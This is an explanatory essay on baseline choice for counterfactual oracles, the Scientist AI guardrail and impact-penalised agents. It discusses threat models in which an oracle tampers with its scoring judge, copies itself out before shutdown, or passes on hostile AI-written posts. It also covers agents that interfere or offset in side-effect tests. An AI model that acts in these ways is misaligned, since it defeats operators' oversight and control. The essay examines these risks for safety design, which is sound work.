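In the forum discussion about slow learning from rare erasures, participants also disagree about whether the design is secure. One critic objects that it relies on outwitting a superintelligence at engineering, where a single forgotten corner case could be fatal. Another participant replies that this is true of AI safety as a whole. The critic then asks why manipulation happens and why the design should be expected to remove the cause. The explanation is that manipulation is rewarded when a person, or a machine open to manipulation, reads an answer that can still earn a reward. The design keeps the answers that people read separate from the answers that earn rewards.

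The critic thinks this only moves the problem to the judge. An oracle that forecasts a share price might get a perfect score by tampering with the machine that tracks the price, or use that machine to escape. The operators could not catch this by reading the answer, because they have agreed not to read it.

One reply is to make the judge so simple that it only computes the distance between the oracle's answer and the correct value. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* takes this approach, and in the comments its author suggests that the remaining risk is much smaller than in ordinary reinforcement learning. For a bed count, the judge only subtracts one number from another, and it is hard to see how the answer "412" could corrupt that calculation.

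However, a simple judge does not determine what the system learns to pursue. The system might learn to minimise the true distance between its answer and the correct value, or whatever distance the judge reports. As the author explains in the same comments, systems with these two goals behave identically in every episode without tampering. We therefore cannot tell from good scores which goal the system has learned.

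The critics also argue that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would know that an almost identical version will face a similar question after its shutdown, and that it may try to escape if it wants that version to succeed. The reply is that the designers choose the reward, and a reward for the current question alone gives the oracle no reason to help later versions. This is a good reply if the oracle maximises the reward it was given. A trained system might not, and one participant who defends the design concedes that making sure it does may be a hard problem.

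The shutdown may also fail. The oracle needs time to compute its answer, and the critic asks what would stop it from copying itself elsewhere before the operators switch it off. Nothing in the reward prevents this, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the containment is perfect.

### Hostile text from the erased world

An honest oracle with a secure judge can still return dangerous text. Wei Dai proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period if nobody saw the answer, so that researchers could read their own future work early. If the answer was erased, a machine-learning model would score the predicted posts by their similarity to the posts that readers rated highest. Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) that Wei Dai had won the prize for the best question to a counterfactual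 oracle. He wrote that the best entries had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

Wei Dai acknowledges in the entry that the oracle might write text that attacks the similarity model, and that a simpler measure might then be necessary. Another participant objects that an AI might have written some of those posts to manipulate their readers. If a hostile AI gains access to the forum in the world where nobody sees the answer, and its posts become popular, an accurate oracle has to include them in its answer. Researchers in the real world then read them, possibly before anybody has built that AI, and the posts may persuade them to build it.

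The suggested remedy is to ask about a more secure forum, such as a private one inside a research team. This makes it harder for an outside AI to post, but it does not help if the AI controls the team's computers.

A hostile AI might write posts simply to manipulate people in its own world, and the oracle would still copy them into ours. It is less clear that the AI would try to reach our world deliberately, since nobody in its own world reads the prediction. It would have to sacrifice something in a world where the draw erased the answer to gain influence in one where the draw did not. Decision theorists study this kind of choice under the name *counterfactual mugging*.

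The risk grows with the number of texts people request. Suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance of writing some of the top posts in a given period, and the oracle answers with one possible set of posts drawn at random. Each answer then has a 1% chance of containing hostile text. If researchers read 100 independently drawn answers, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Oracles can also pass such text back from the more distant future. In another contest entry, people promise that if the oracle stays silent, a week later they will write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. If they consult another oracle during the week, they may include its message in their own, and so on. A hostile AI that appears in ten years could then reach the present through about 520 weekly steps.

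In the comments, participants propose that after an erasure people stop using oracles until the forecast period ends, with insurance to compensate those who lose answers. The world that the oracle describes then contains no messages from later oracles, which breaks the chain and keeps a second answer out of the first one's baseline. A hostile AI that appears within the forecast period can still write the text, so shorter periods are safer. If the chance of its appearing is 1% a year, it is about 0.02% in a given week.

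Limiting the length of the answer also helps. A whole number from 0 to 1,023 carries ten bits, which leaves little room for a persuasive message. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the system to a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. People always read its answer, so it has no erased world, but a hostile AI could still influence the oracle's choice. A commenter on the contest warns that if one of the listed actions would stop such an AI from taking over, the oracle might recommend a different one, because the AI could give it the maximum reward once it had taken over.

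## What does silence tell people who expected an answer?

A system that releases nothing cannot pass on hostile text, and it gives officials no number to act on. But officials who expect an answer every Monday will notice when none arrives. What they should conclude from that depends on which answers usually get through.

Suppose the ministry's system produces an alarming answer on 10% of Mondays. A guardrail blocks 60% of the alarming answers and none of the others, and technical faults stop 2% of the rest. In 10,000 Mondays there are 1,000 alarming answers, of which the guardrail blocks 600 and faults stop another 8. Faults also stop 180 of the 9,000 other answers. So 608 of the 788 missing answers are alarming, and an official who knows these rates and sees a blank screen should think it about 77% likely that the missing answer was alarming.

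Silence can also be reassuring. Suppose the system sends an alert only when it expects a shortage. Shortages follow 10% of Mondays, and the system sends an alert on 90% of those Mondays and on 5% of the others. If no alert arrives, the probability of a shortage falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Now suppose a guardrail blocks half of the alerts and nobody tells the officials. The probability of a shortage after a Monday without an alert is then about 5.9%, but the officials still believe it is 1.2%.

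These inferences affect the baseline even when the null action is an intervention, because the officials in the imagined world don't know that somebody stipulated the blank. They react as they would to any other blank screen, so P(shortage | do(answer = blank)) includes the effects of their mistake. With the weekly service, they may prepare for an emergency that nobody predicted, and with the alert service, they may relax when they shouldn't.

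### Why withholding looks like bad news

Economists have a standard argument about people who choose not to reveal what they know. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods.

Suppose each hospital has between one and five free wards, with each number equally likely. Its manager can send the ministry the true number or send nothing, and wants the ministry to think the hospital has as much room as possible. If no manager sent anything, the ministry's best guess for every hospital would be three, so managers with four or five free wards do better by reporting. The silent hospitals then have one, two or three free wards, with an average of two, so managers with three also report. That leaves hospitals with one or two, whose average is 1.5, so managers with two report as well. Only hospitals with one free ward have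 nothing to gain from reporting, and the ministry should assume that any silent hospital has just one.

Economists call this process unravelling. It happens only if the ministry can verify reports, reporting costs little, everyone knows the managers have the figures, and the ministry draws the right conclusion from silence.

Silence can be informative even when the predictor has no motive to hide bad news. The Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to have no such motive, because it is supposed to have no interest in what officials believe. But in the weekly example, the guardrail blocks answers because of what they contain, so a blank screen is still a sign of trouble. A ministry press office that publishes only reassuring forecasts would be closer to the economists' argument, because it cares what the public believes.

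### A laboratory test

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument with 324 participants at Harvard Business School, who played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report the number or skip the report, but could not lie. After a skip, the other player, the receiver, saw a blank message area, and the instructions made clear that this happened only when the sender chose it. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the true number was.

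If unravelling were complete, every sender with a number above 1 would report it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank. Senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, roughly as predicted, but only 44.5% of the 2s. They also reported 11% of the 1s.

At these rates, the number behind a blank message averaged about 1.7. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3. Someone with no information should guess 3, so receivers did treat silence as bad news, but not as bad as it was. Senders with a 2 therefore gained by hiding it. Under the experiment's payment formula, a guess of 2 paid the sender about 17 units and a guess of 2.5 paid about 38.

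After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked participants how often they thought senders had reported each number. Receivers knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. So they overestimated the chance that a blank meant a 2 or a 3.

Experience helped only when it came with feedback:

| Version of the experiment | Participants | Average guess after a blank |
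|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 114 | 2.24 |
| Random roles, no feedback | 120 | 2.28 |
| Random roles, feedback after every round | 90 | 1.90 |

When participants learned the true number after each round, their behaviour eventually matched the theory. Without this feedback, playing both roles made little difference. Near the end, participants also saw how often senders had reported each number, but this did not produce full unravelling among those who had received no earlier feedback. In the journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) conclude that many receivers are not sceptical enough about missing information unless they get repeated feedback.

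A Predictor that models officials as perfect reasoners would therefore probably overestimate their reaction to an unfamiliar blank, but assuming that they ignore it would also be wrong. Their reaction probably depends on how often they have seen blanks before and what they learned afterwards. A ministry learns slowly because it has to wait 30 days to find out whether the beds ran out, and it may never find out what the withheld answer was.

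We can't infer from the experiment how strongly officials in a real ministry would react. Its participants, mostly undergraduates, knew that every blank was deliberate, whereas officials can blame a technical fault. But Jin and colleagues also cite evidence from real markets. Film studios sometimes keep weaker films from critics until release, and earlier research suggests that audiences don't fully recognise this as a sign of lower quality. A column on the research at VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, recommends that policymakers help customers interpret silence. A ministry could do the same for its officials by telling them how often the system fails and how often its guardrail withholds an answer.

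### What to send in place of an answer

Instead of a blank, officials could receive a fixed reply, such as "No forecast this week", whose wording doesn't depend on what the Predictor computed. If the Scaffold sends this reply only after blocking an alarming answer, officials will learn to treat it as an alarm. The reply carries no information about the blocked answer only if the decision to send it doesn't depend on that answer, for example because a calendar or a random draw decides.

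A random draw can also make guardrail blanks less revealing. In the weekly example, suppose the draw blocks 20% of all answers before the guardrail checks the rest. The probability that a blank replaced an alarming answer then falls from 77% to about 26%. However, officials get no answer on about 26% of Mondays instead of 8%.

A number is a poor choice for the fixed reply. Officials who think it is a forecast will act on it, so the imagined world will still contain the effects of a forecast. With the bank's reaction map from the earlier example, a newspaper that always prints 10% makes the probability of a run 10%, while one that always prints 50% makes it about 48%. Either choice makes the system's own answer irrelevant, but it also determines the probability of a run. An empty reply, which Heitzig uses as the anchor of his construction for oracles, at least doesn't suggest a probability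 by itself.

A stated refusal gives a reason. "The system is down for maintenance" makes a blank less alarming, if officials believe it. "We withheld the forecast because publishing it might cause harm" reveals much of what the guardrail was supposed to hide. A vaguer reason, such as "the system is too uncertain", may be a pretext. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an institution can deliberately reduce a model's confidence on chosen inputs and then use the uncertainty as an excuse to deny people services. Officials who know this have reason to distrust even an honest statement of uncertainty.

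If the ministry has a predefined mitigating action, such as always postponing operations when no forecast arrives, then what the officials infer from the blank doesn't affect that decision, and the Predictor doesn't need to estimate it. The Predictor may still need to estimate what hospital managers or journalists infer.

To see how much these baselines can differ, suppose the probability of a shortage is 10% if the ministry keeps to its normal schedule and 4% if it postpones operations. The middle column of the table gives an assumed probability that officials postpone operations after each null action.

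| What takes the place of the answer | Probability that officials postpone | Probability of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reply sent on a known schedule | 5% | 9.7% |
| An unexplained blank | 70% | 5.8% |
| A refusal that mentions danger | 95% | 4.3% |
| A predefined decision to postpone | 100% | 4.0% |

Every row has the same number of patients and beds on Monday morning, but a shortage is more than twice as likely in the first row as in the last because the officials differ in what they receive and do.

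### "No prediction" in the Scientist AI

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues write a withheld answer as *noprediction*. Only the Scaffold can release this symbol, because the Predictor always computes a number.

In the formal model, every released answer is a variable that can affect later events. Binary digits encode the answer's probability, and one extra digit records whether the Scaffold has withheld it. The Predictor can therefore answer questions about withholding, such as how likely a shortage would be if an intervention set the output to *noprediction*. It can answer them well only if it has learned how people respond to that symbol. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases of performative prediction to the training data, and such cases could include withheld answers. They also require training to give substantial weight to the kinds of questions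 about harm that the guardrail uses.

Officials who see the symbol know that the Scaffold withheld something. This matters most in the alert service, where they couldn't otherwise tell a blocked alert from a Monday with nothing to report. But they don't know why it was withheld. Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining in safety-critical settings when the Predictor's uncertainty is large, so the symbol may mean either that an answer was dangerous or that the system didn't have a good one.

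The symbol can also trigger what they call a safe fallback policy. For the ministry, this could mean postponing operations or having a doctor review the hospital reports. This policy serves the same purpose as the 2025 proposal's predefined mitigating action, but it can affect the real ministry as well as the imagined one. The fallback also affects which answers the guardrail blocks, because the guardrail compares each answer with what would happen if the Scaffold withheld it.

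### Harm measured against silence

The designers specify a harmful event, H, such as patients dying because no beds are free. The Scaffold has a number q that it could release, and c is the context available to it. The guardrail then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(*noprediction*)),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p. If Δ is at or above a threshold α, the Scaffold releases *noprediction*. Otherwise it releases q.

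Suppose α is 0.5 and H has a probability of 0.02 if the Scaffold releases the answer. Whether it does so depends on how dangerous silence would be:

| Probability of harm after silence | Probability of harm after the answer | Δ | What the Scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | Withholds the answer |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.42 | Releases the answer |

The answer and its effects are the same in both rows, but the Scaffold's decision changes once the probability of harm given silence rises above about 0.012. An error in the estimate for silence can therefore be as serious as an error in the estimate for the answer. If the true probability of harm given silence is 0.01 and the Predictor estimates 0.03, the Scaffold releases an answer that the rule should have blocked.

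LawZero's public summary describes a guardrail that withholds any answer it judges too risky, but the formula measures only the risk that releasing the answer adds. An answer followed by a high probability of harm can therefore pass if silence would be about as bad.

Log-odds also make the permitted increase in probability depend on the starting point. A threshold of 0.5 allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of up to about 1.65. If the probability of harm is 1% under silence, an answer can raise it to about 1.6% and still pass. If it is 50% under silence, an answer can raise it to about 62%, an increase of 12 percentage points. The rule treats these two increases as equal, but designers who care about the expected number of deaths may find the second much worse.

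In the 2025 proposal, a second instance of the Scientist AI checks answers for violations of ethical constraints as well as harm. This check is less precise because Bengio and colleagues don't specify what to compare an answer with. An instance that blocked every answer with a probability of harm above 1% would block the answer in both rows of the table, including the row where silence is more dangerous. The 2026 rule avoids this mistake if the Predictor estimates the effects of silence correctly.

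#### One missing answer or permanent silence

The guardrail's comparison changes one released answer to *noprediction* and leaves the rules for all other questions unchanged. If the ministry asks about 40 hospitals, the imagined world has 39 ordinary forecasts and one *noprediction*. The symbol would probably draw attention to that hospital, and its manager might get worried calls from patients.

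To judge the system as a whole, Bengio and colleagues instead compare it with a world in which the Scaffold answers every question with *noprediction*. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount relative to that world. People there would soon stop expecting forecasts, so a symbol that causes alarm when it appears once might cause none after a year. Researchers who measure the side effects of an AI system's actions face a similar choice of comparison.

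Each answer can pass the guardrail's test even though the system as a whole fails it. Suppose harm has a probability of 1% under permanent silence, and each of the year's 52 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Every answer is far below the threshold of 0.5. If the increases simply add up, the log-odds rise by 5.2 and the probability of harm reaches about 65%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could combine in this way. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but this requires knowing how the increases combine.

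### When silence is dangerous

Bengio and colleagues say their framework assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option and that people do nothing unusual when the Scaffold abstains. They write that the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining is itself risky.

Misjudging the effect of silence can make the system withhold a useful warning. Suppose it correctly forecasts a severe shortage. If officials see the forecast, they open spare wards, and the probability of deaths from the shortage is 2%. If they see nothing, they act late, and the probability is 3%. With accurate estimates, the guardrail releases the warning, as in the second row of the earlier table. But suppose the Predictor has learned from quieter weeks that silence is almost harmless, and puts the probability of harm from silence at 0.5%. The estimated log-odds of harm are then about 1.4 higher with the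 warning than without it, so the Scaffold withholds it. Over a thousand such Mondays, this mistake would cause about ten additional shortages with deaths.

Sometimes both the answer and silence are dangerous. If silence gives a 3% probability of harm and the answer gives 6%, the difference in log-odds is about 0.72. The Scaffold withholds the answer and leaves the ministry with a 3% risk. A better response may exist, such as a different warning with instructions for hospital managers, but comparing one answer with silence will not reveal it.

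A fallback policy can help, but it also changes the baseline against which answers are tested. Suppose the ministry has no fallback, so silence gives a 3% probability of harm and the Scaffold releases an answer that gives 2%. The ministry then decides to postpone operations whenever it sees *noprediction*, which lowers the probability after silence to 1%, so the same answer now fails the test. This is a good result if H includes everything that matters, because the fallback is safer than the answer. But if H covers only deaths from bed shortages, the comparison ignores patients whose condition worsens while they wait for a postponed operation. The guardrail could then make the ministry postpone operations more often than it should.

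Bengio and colleagues illustrate their safety argument with a Scientist AI that serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and decides whether the chatbot's replies are safe. They don't use the example to discuss abstention, but a user in acute distress who gets no reply may be harmed by the silence. A prepared message with the number of a crisis line would be both a fixed reply and a mitigating action. If the chatbot sends this message whenever the guardrail blocks a reply, the guardrail should compare each reply with the message rather than with silence, which users would never get.

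The danger of silence can also change as people learn what it means. Suppose H is a run on the bank, and a newspaper's readers know nothing about the guardrail. A forecast of 90% would make the probability of a run 90%, but a missing forecast leaves it at 10%. The difference in log-odds is about 4.4, so the Scaffold withholds the forecast. After several banks fail, readers realise that forecasts go missing before a run, and a missing forecast now makes the probability 86%. The difference falls to about 0.4, so the Scaffold releases the next bad forecast. If it keeps doing so, missing forecasts will again come mostly from technical faults. Readers may gradually stop worrying about them, and the Scaffold would then start withholding bad forecasts again.

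The laboratory results suggest that readers would learn this slowly unless they got clear feedback, and a bank failure reported next to a blank space is very clear. The Predictor would have to account for what readers had learned. It has no memory of earlier questions, so it can tell the first missing forecast from the tenth only if the Scaffold includes the history in the context c, which Bengio and colleagues make optional.

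## How much of the past and future changes if the system is absent?

A ministry that has received a forecast every Monday for ten years employs people to run the system and pays for it from a budget that could have bought hospital beds. Its officials have stopped telephoning the hospitals on Sunday evenings. All of this would still be true if the system gave no forecast this Monday. If nobody had ever built the system, none of it would be true, and the ministry would have found another way to plan. Anyone who specifies a baseline must therefore decide when the imagined history departs from the actual one and how long the absence lasts. The duration matters because officials behave differently when they miss one forecast than when they will never get another.

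### What would have filled the gap

Without the system, the ministry might have kept up its Sunday calls, hired three statisticians or bought a similar system from another company. The phrase "if the system had never existed" doesn't specify which of these to assume, yet that assumption can matter more than removing the system. In the earlier bank example, a newspaper without one AI's forecast might have printed another's, so the baseline would still include a published forecast. The probability of a run would then be 10% if the other forecast was 10%, and 90% if it was 90%.

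Arbital's *Low impact*, an article about AI systems designed to have few side effects, calls a similar difficulty "the problem of the backup AGI" and credits Armstrong with noticing it first. Two AI systems share a task, and if either stops, the other does all of it. Each system therefore has almost no effect compared with a world in which it does nothing, although the two together may have a very large one. The same problem could arise with two newspapers. Suppose each has a forecast of 90% ready, and either forecast alone would raise the probability of a run from 10% to 90%. If each paper's guardrail compares printing with not printing on the assumption that the other paper will print, the added risk is zero, so both print.

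Replacements cause a further problem if they resemble the original system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a model might predict that similarly trained models will make similar predictions. Even when describing a world without itself, it could then choose its answer as if it were also choosing theirs, and look for one that would come true once people read it from them. The original feedback loop could therefore continue through a replacement, such as another company's model.

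For this reason the paper concludes that the imagined world should probably contain no powerful AI systems. But the models it discusses accept only observations as premises, so the questioner can't state as a premise that no such systems exist and has to supply an observation that makes these systems unlikely. The paper's suggestions include a disaster that destroys chip factories, a large rise in the price of computing power, a catastrophic solar flare, and a nuclear war that enough AI safety researchers survive.

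These premises suit the paper's main purpose of obtaining the research people would produce in such a world, but they are much less suitable for a question about hospital beds. A solar flare that stops chip production may also cut the hospitals' electricity, and the forecast would include the resulting shortage. An intervention could set the number of AI systems to zero without a flare, but the Predictor would still have to estimate how every hospital, supplier and laboratory that uses them would manage without them.

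The paper also considers asking about the past, when powerful AI systems were less likely to exist. But a model's own existence is evidence about how the past turned out. If the model uses this evidence, it may make every imagined history lead to its own creation, possibly earlier than in reality. The evidence also contradicts the premise that the model never existed, so a predictor that treats this premise as an observation may face the undefined probabilities described earlier.

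### Which past to keep

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that when people imagine that something had gone differently, they normally keep nearly all of the past the same. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

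Lewis calls this *back-tracking*. He accepts it in special contexts, but in ordinary reasoning we assume that the quarrel still happened and that Jim somehow overcomes his pride. An official back-tracks in the same way if she reasons that, for the screen to be blank on Monday, the power would have to have failed on Sunday.

But the past cannot stay exactly the same right up to the imagined event. Suppose a match was lying still, a foot from the striking surface, until noon. If somebody had struck it at noon, it would have had to start moving a little earlier. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period in which the imagined history departs from the actual one.

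To explain why the departure comes late, he compares possible worlds in which President Nixon presses a button that launches nuclear missiles. He assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic and that in actual history Nixon doesn't press it. Any world that matches ours until shortly before the button is pressed must then break one of our laws, which Lewis calls a miracle. He considers four kinds of world:

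| What happens | Miracles needed | Match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the missiles launch | One tiny miracle | Exact until shortly before he presses it |
| Nixon presses the button and no law is ever broken | None | Never exact, even in the remote past |
| The launch signal vanishes after he presses the button, but fingerprints and memories remain | Two tiny miracles | Exact until shortly before, then only approximate |
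| The signal vanishes along with every trace of what he did | One tiny miracle and one huge one | Exact before and exact again soon afterwards |

We think that if Nixon had pressed the button, the missiles would have launched, so the first world has to count as the closest to ours. Lewis gets this result by ranking four priorities. The first is to avoid large, widespread miracles. The second is to keep the largest possible region of space and time exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid small miracles. The fourth, approximate resemblance, counts for little or nothing.

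On this ranking, a signal that fails in a cable on Monday morning is a small change that leaves the past intact up to that moment. A decision ten years ago not to build the system might need an equally small miracle, perhaps in one manager's brain, but about 520 Mondays would then differ from what actually happened. If a question says only that the system "does not exist" on Monday, Lewis's priorities therefore favour a late disappearance. For example, somebody might decide on Friday to remove the system, and a crew might take it away over the weekend. The ministry would still have its staff, budget and habits, and officials would ask why the forecast was missing.

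The question could instead specify today's ministry, with the same wards and staff but no trace that the system ever existed. This resembles the last row of the table. Something would have to rewrite the contracts, the files and everyone's memories. Without such a miracle, the never-existed baseline requires ten years of different history, so the Predictor has to estimate a decade of hospital budgets before it can estimate this month's free beds.

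Lewis doesn't claim that one way of keeping the past fixed suits every purpose. We could say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, depending on which facts about him we keep. Similarly, we have to choose whether the ministry without a system keeps the money it would have spent on one. Even when the change comes late, Lewis expects that the transition could often happen in several ways. For example, an answer could go missing because a cable broke or because an official withheld it, and people who noticed would react differently to each.

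*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) raises another objection, this one from physics, to Lewis's analysis in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. It argues that, because of thermodynamically irreversible processes, the analysis often fails to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. This challenges his explanation of why we keep the past fixed, but a causal model with do() doesn't need that explanation, because its rules leave events before the intervention unchanged.

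Lewis considers a rule much like this before he turns to similarity between worlds. He finds that it works well for suppositions about a particular time but cannot handle one with no date, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". "If the system had never existed" has the same problem until somebody specifies when history changes and what the people who would have built the system do instead.

### A machine that might not have started

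A random event can provide the small, late change without a miracle. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an early post by Armstrong, proposes defining a world without an AI by sending the AI's effect through a random event that has a small probability of undoing it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a device in which the signal that switches on the AI travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. If X means that the signal gets through, the world without an active AI is the world given ¬X (not X).

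They use this world to limit what the AI does. The AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. One version of R uses a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the combination of values that these variables have in world w, then

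R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

The penalty is therefore the largest change in the probability of any such combination. A predictor could use the same device to answer a question given ¬X, with no penalty. As with a randomly erased answer, the condition would not be evidence of a flu epidemic or a power failure, because the gas behaves the same way whether or not either happens.

But under ¬X, the designers have still built the AI, spent their money and hired their staff, and the machine then fails to start. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people would probably doubt their estimate of the gas's reliability and try again. If the ministry's engineers got the system running by Tuesday, it would be absent for only one day of the ten-year forecast. For it to be absent for all ten years, everyone would have to agree in advance never to try again, and even then the ministry would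 start looking for a replacement.

To reduce the difference further, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active. A weekly forecast would reveal whether it is. One of their solutions is to put something else in the box that produces a message when the AI is off, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. For the ministry, a statistician could write the forecast on Mondays when the AI is off. Officials would then never see a blank, but the baseline would describe a city that follows the statistician's forecast.

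The paper also shows what can go wrong when a system must assume something it can see is false. Two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid, one calculating the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes the other is switched off, which works because neither can observe the other. If they were robots that could meet, each would have to invent a complicated explanation for the other's activity, and their behaviour would become undefined. A Predictor that must assume it never existed, but has last Monday's forecast in its context, is in a similar position. The Scaffold would have to remove the old forecasts and everything that mentions them, or the Predictor would need a causal model with a separate copy of the past.

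### One missing answer or all of them

The assumption must also specify how long the system is absent. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* asks why a counterfactual oracle shouldn't assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the present one. People could then ask again after the first answer was erased, without spoiling that answer.

According to the reply, the oracle would have to describe a world in which all its answers are erased. If it expects n questions and each answer is erased independently with probability ε, that world has probability εⁿ. In it, Alice, who keeps asking, would probably become very frustrated, and her unusual behaviour would affect the outcome the oracle predicts. The reply favours lowering ε and forbidding people from asking again. This makes an occasional lost answer easier to accept, but it slows learning, as described earlier.

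At an erasure rate of 1%, four erased Mondays in a row have a probability of one in 100 million, and a whole year of them has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁴. Such a run would also make officials suspect that the random draw is broken. If they start out thinking there is one chance in a million that it is broken and erases everything, they should think this about 50% likely after three erasures in a row and about 99% likely after four. The oracle's answer is based on the assumption that the draw works and the erasures are a coincidence, but the officials it describes will call an engineer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that people who see events that are very unlikely in reality but easy to arrange in a simulation may decide that they are living in one.

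An intervention can remove every answer without making the premise improbable. Holtman's planning world, for example, erases answers only inside the model. But the imagined officials still see one blank after another, and the model has to predict how they interpret the blanks.

The ministry could get a more ordinary world by using one random draw for the whole service. If the draw has a 1% chance of suspending forecasts for five weeks, the premise has a probability of 1% however many answers the suspension removes. Officials notified of the suspension have no reason to suspect a fault, but they will still react to its length. They may make do with the hospitals' own figures if they expect the service back in five weeks, but hire statisticians immediately if they expect it never to return. The answer to a question about the next 30 days can therefore depend on whether officials expect forecasts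 after those 30 days.

### Baselines for systems that act

Researchers have worked out the choice most fully for AI agents, whose actions can have unwanted side effects. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as making an AI do its task and "do nothing else". This requires comparing the actual world with some world in which the agent did less.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce the agent's reward at each step by a penalty:

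r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for action aₜ in state sₜ, d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. The baseline can be the state when the agent started (the starting-state baseline), the state if the agent had done nothing since then (the inaction baseline), or the state if it had done nothing in place of its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

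A simulated sushi restaurant shows the problem with using the starting state as the baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt doesn't get it there any faster or slower. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to remove the dish first. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. With either inaction baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the meal.

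In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing since the start, so each step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline avoids this because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact.

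The results also depended on how the researchers measured distance. Their *relative reachability* is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state x, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach x from s. It penalises an agent for losing options that it would have had in the baseline. *Attainable utility* instead compares how much the agent could achieve under many different reward functions. A simpler measure, *unreachability*, considers only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state.

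| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent removes the sushi under relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under unreachability | The agent saves the vase |
| Inaction | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent puts the vase back under several versions of the penalty |
| Stepwise inaction | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase |

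Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that 1 was the best possible and 0 was the unwanted behaviour. In the sushi test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when they used the starting-state baseline. In the vase test, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and several versions with the inaction baseline scored 0. In these tests, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. However, the researchers designed these tiny worlds to produce such failures, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the failures would occur elsewhere.

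The stepwise baseline has its own weaknesses, one of which is that it can miss an action's delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing would no longer save the vase by the time it hits the ground. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing two imagined futures, one that follows the action and one that follows doing nothing, with the agent inactive in both from then on. The vase breaks only in the first future.

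This doesn't catch every delayed effect. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. The door then stays open if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Similarly, a car that has accelerated keeps moving by default, so the agent driving it has no incentive to brake at a red light. In these cases we want the agent to offset the effects of its earlier action. Measuring from the start of the task would encourage this, but it would also bring back the agent's incentive to break the vase unless the designers reward it for keeping the vase safe.

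### What applies to a predictor

A predictor faces the same choice of comparison world. A world without the system's influence has to include everything that would change anyway, such as an influenza wave already on its way to the city. The starting-state baseline would leave out the wave, because it would mean assuming that the city stays as it is today.

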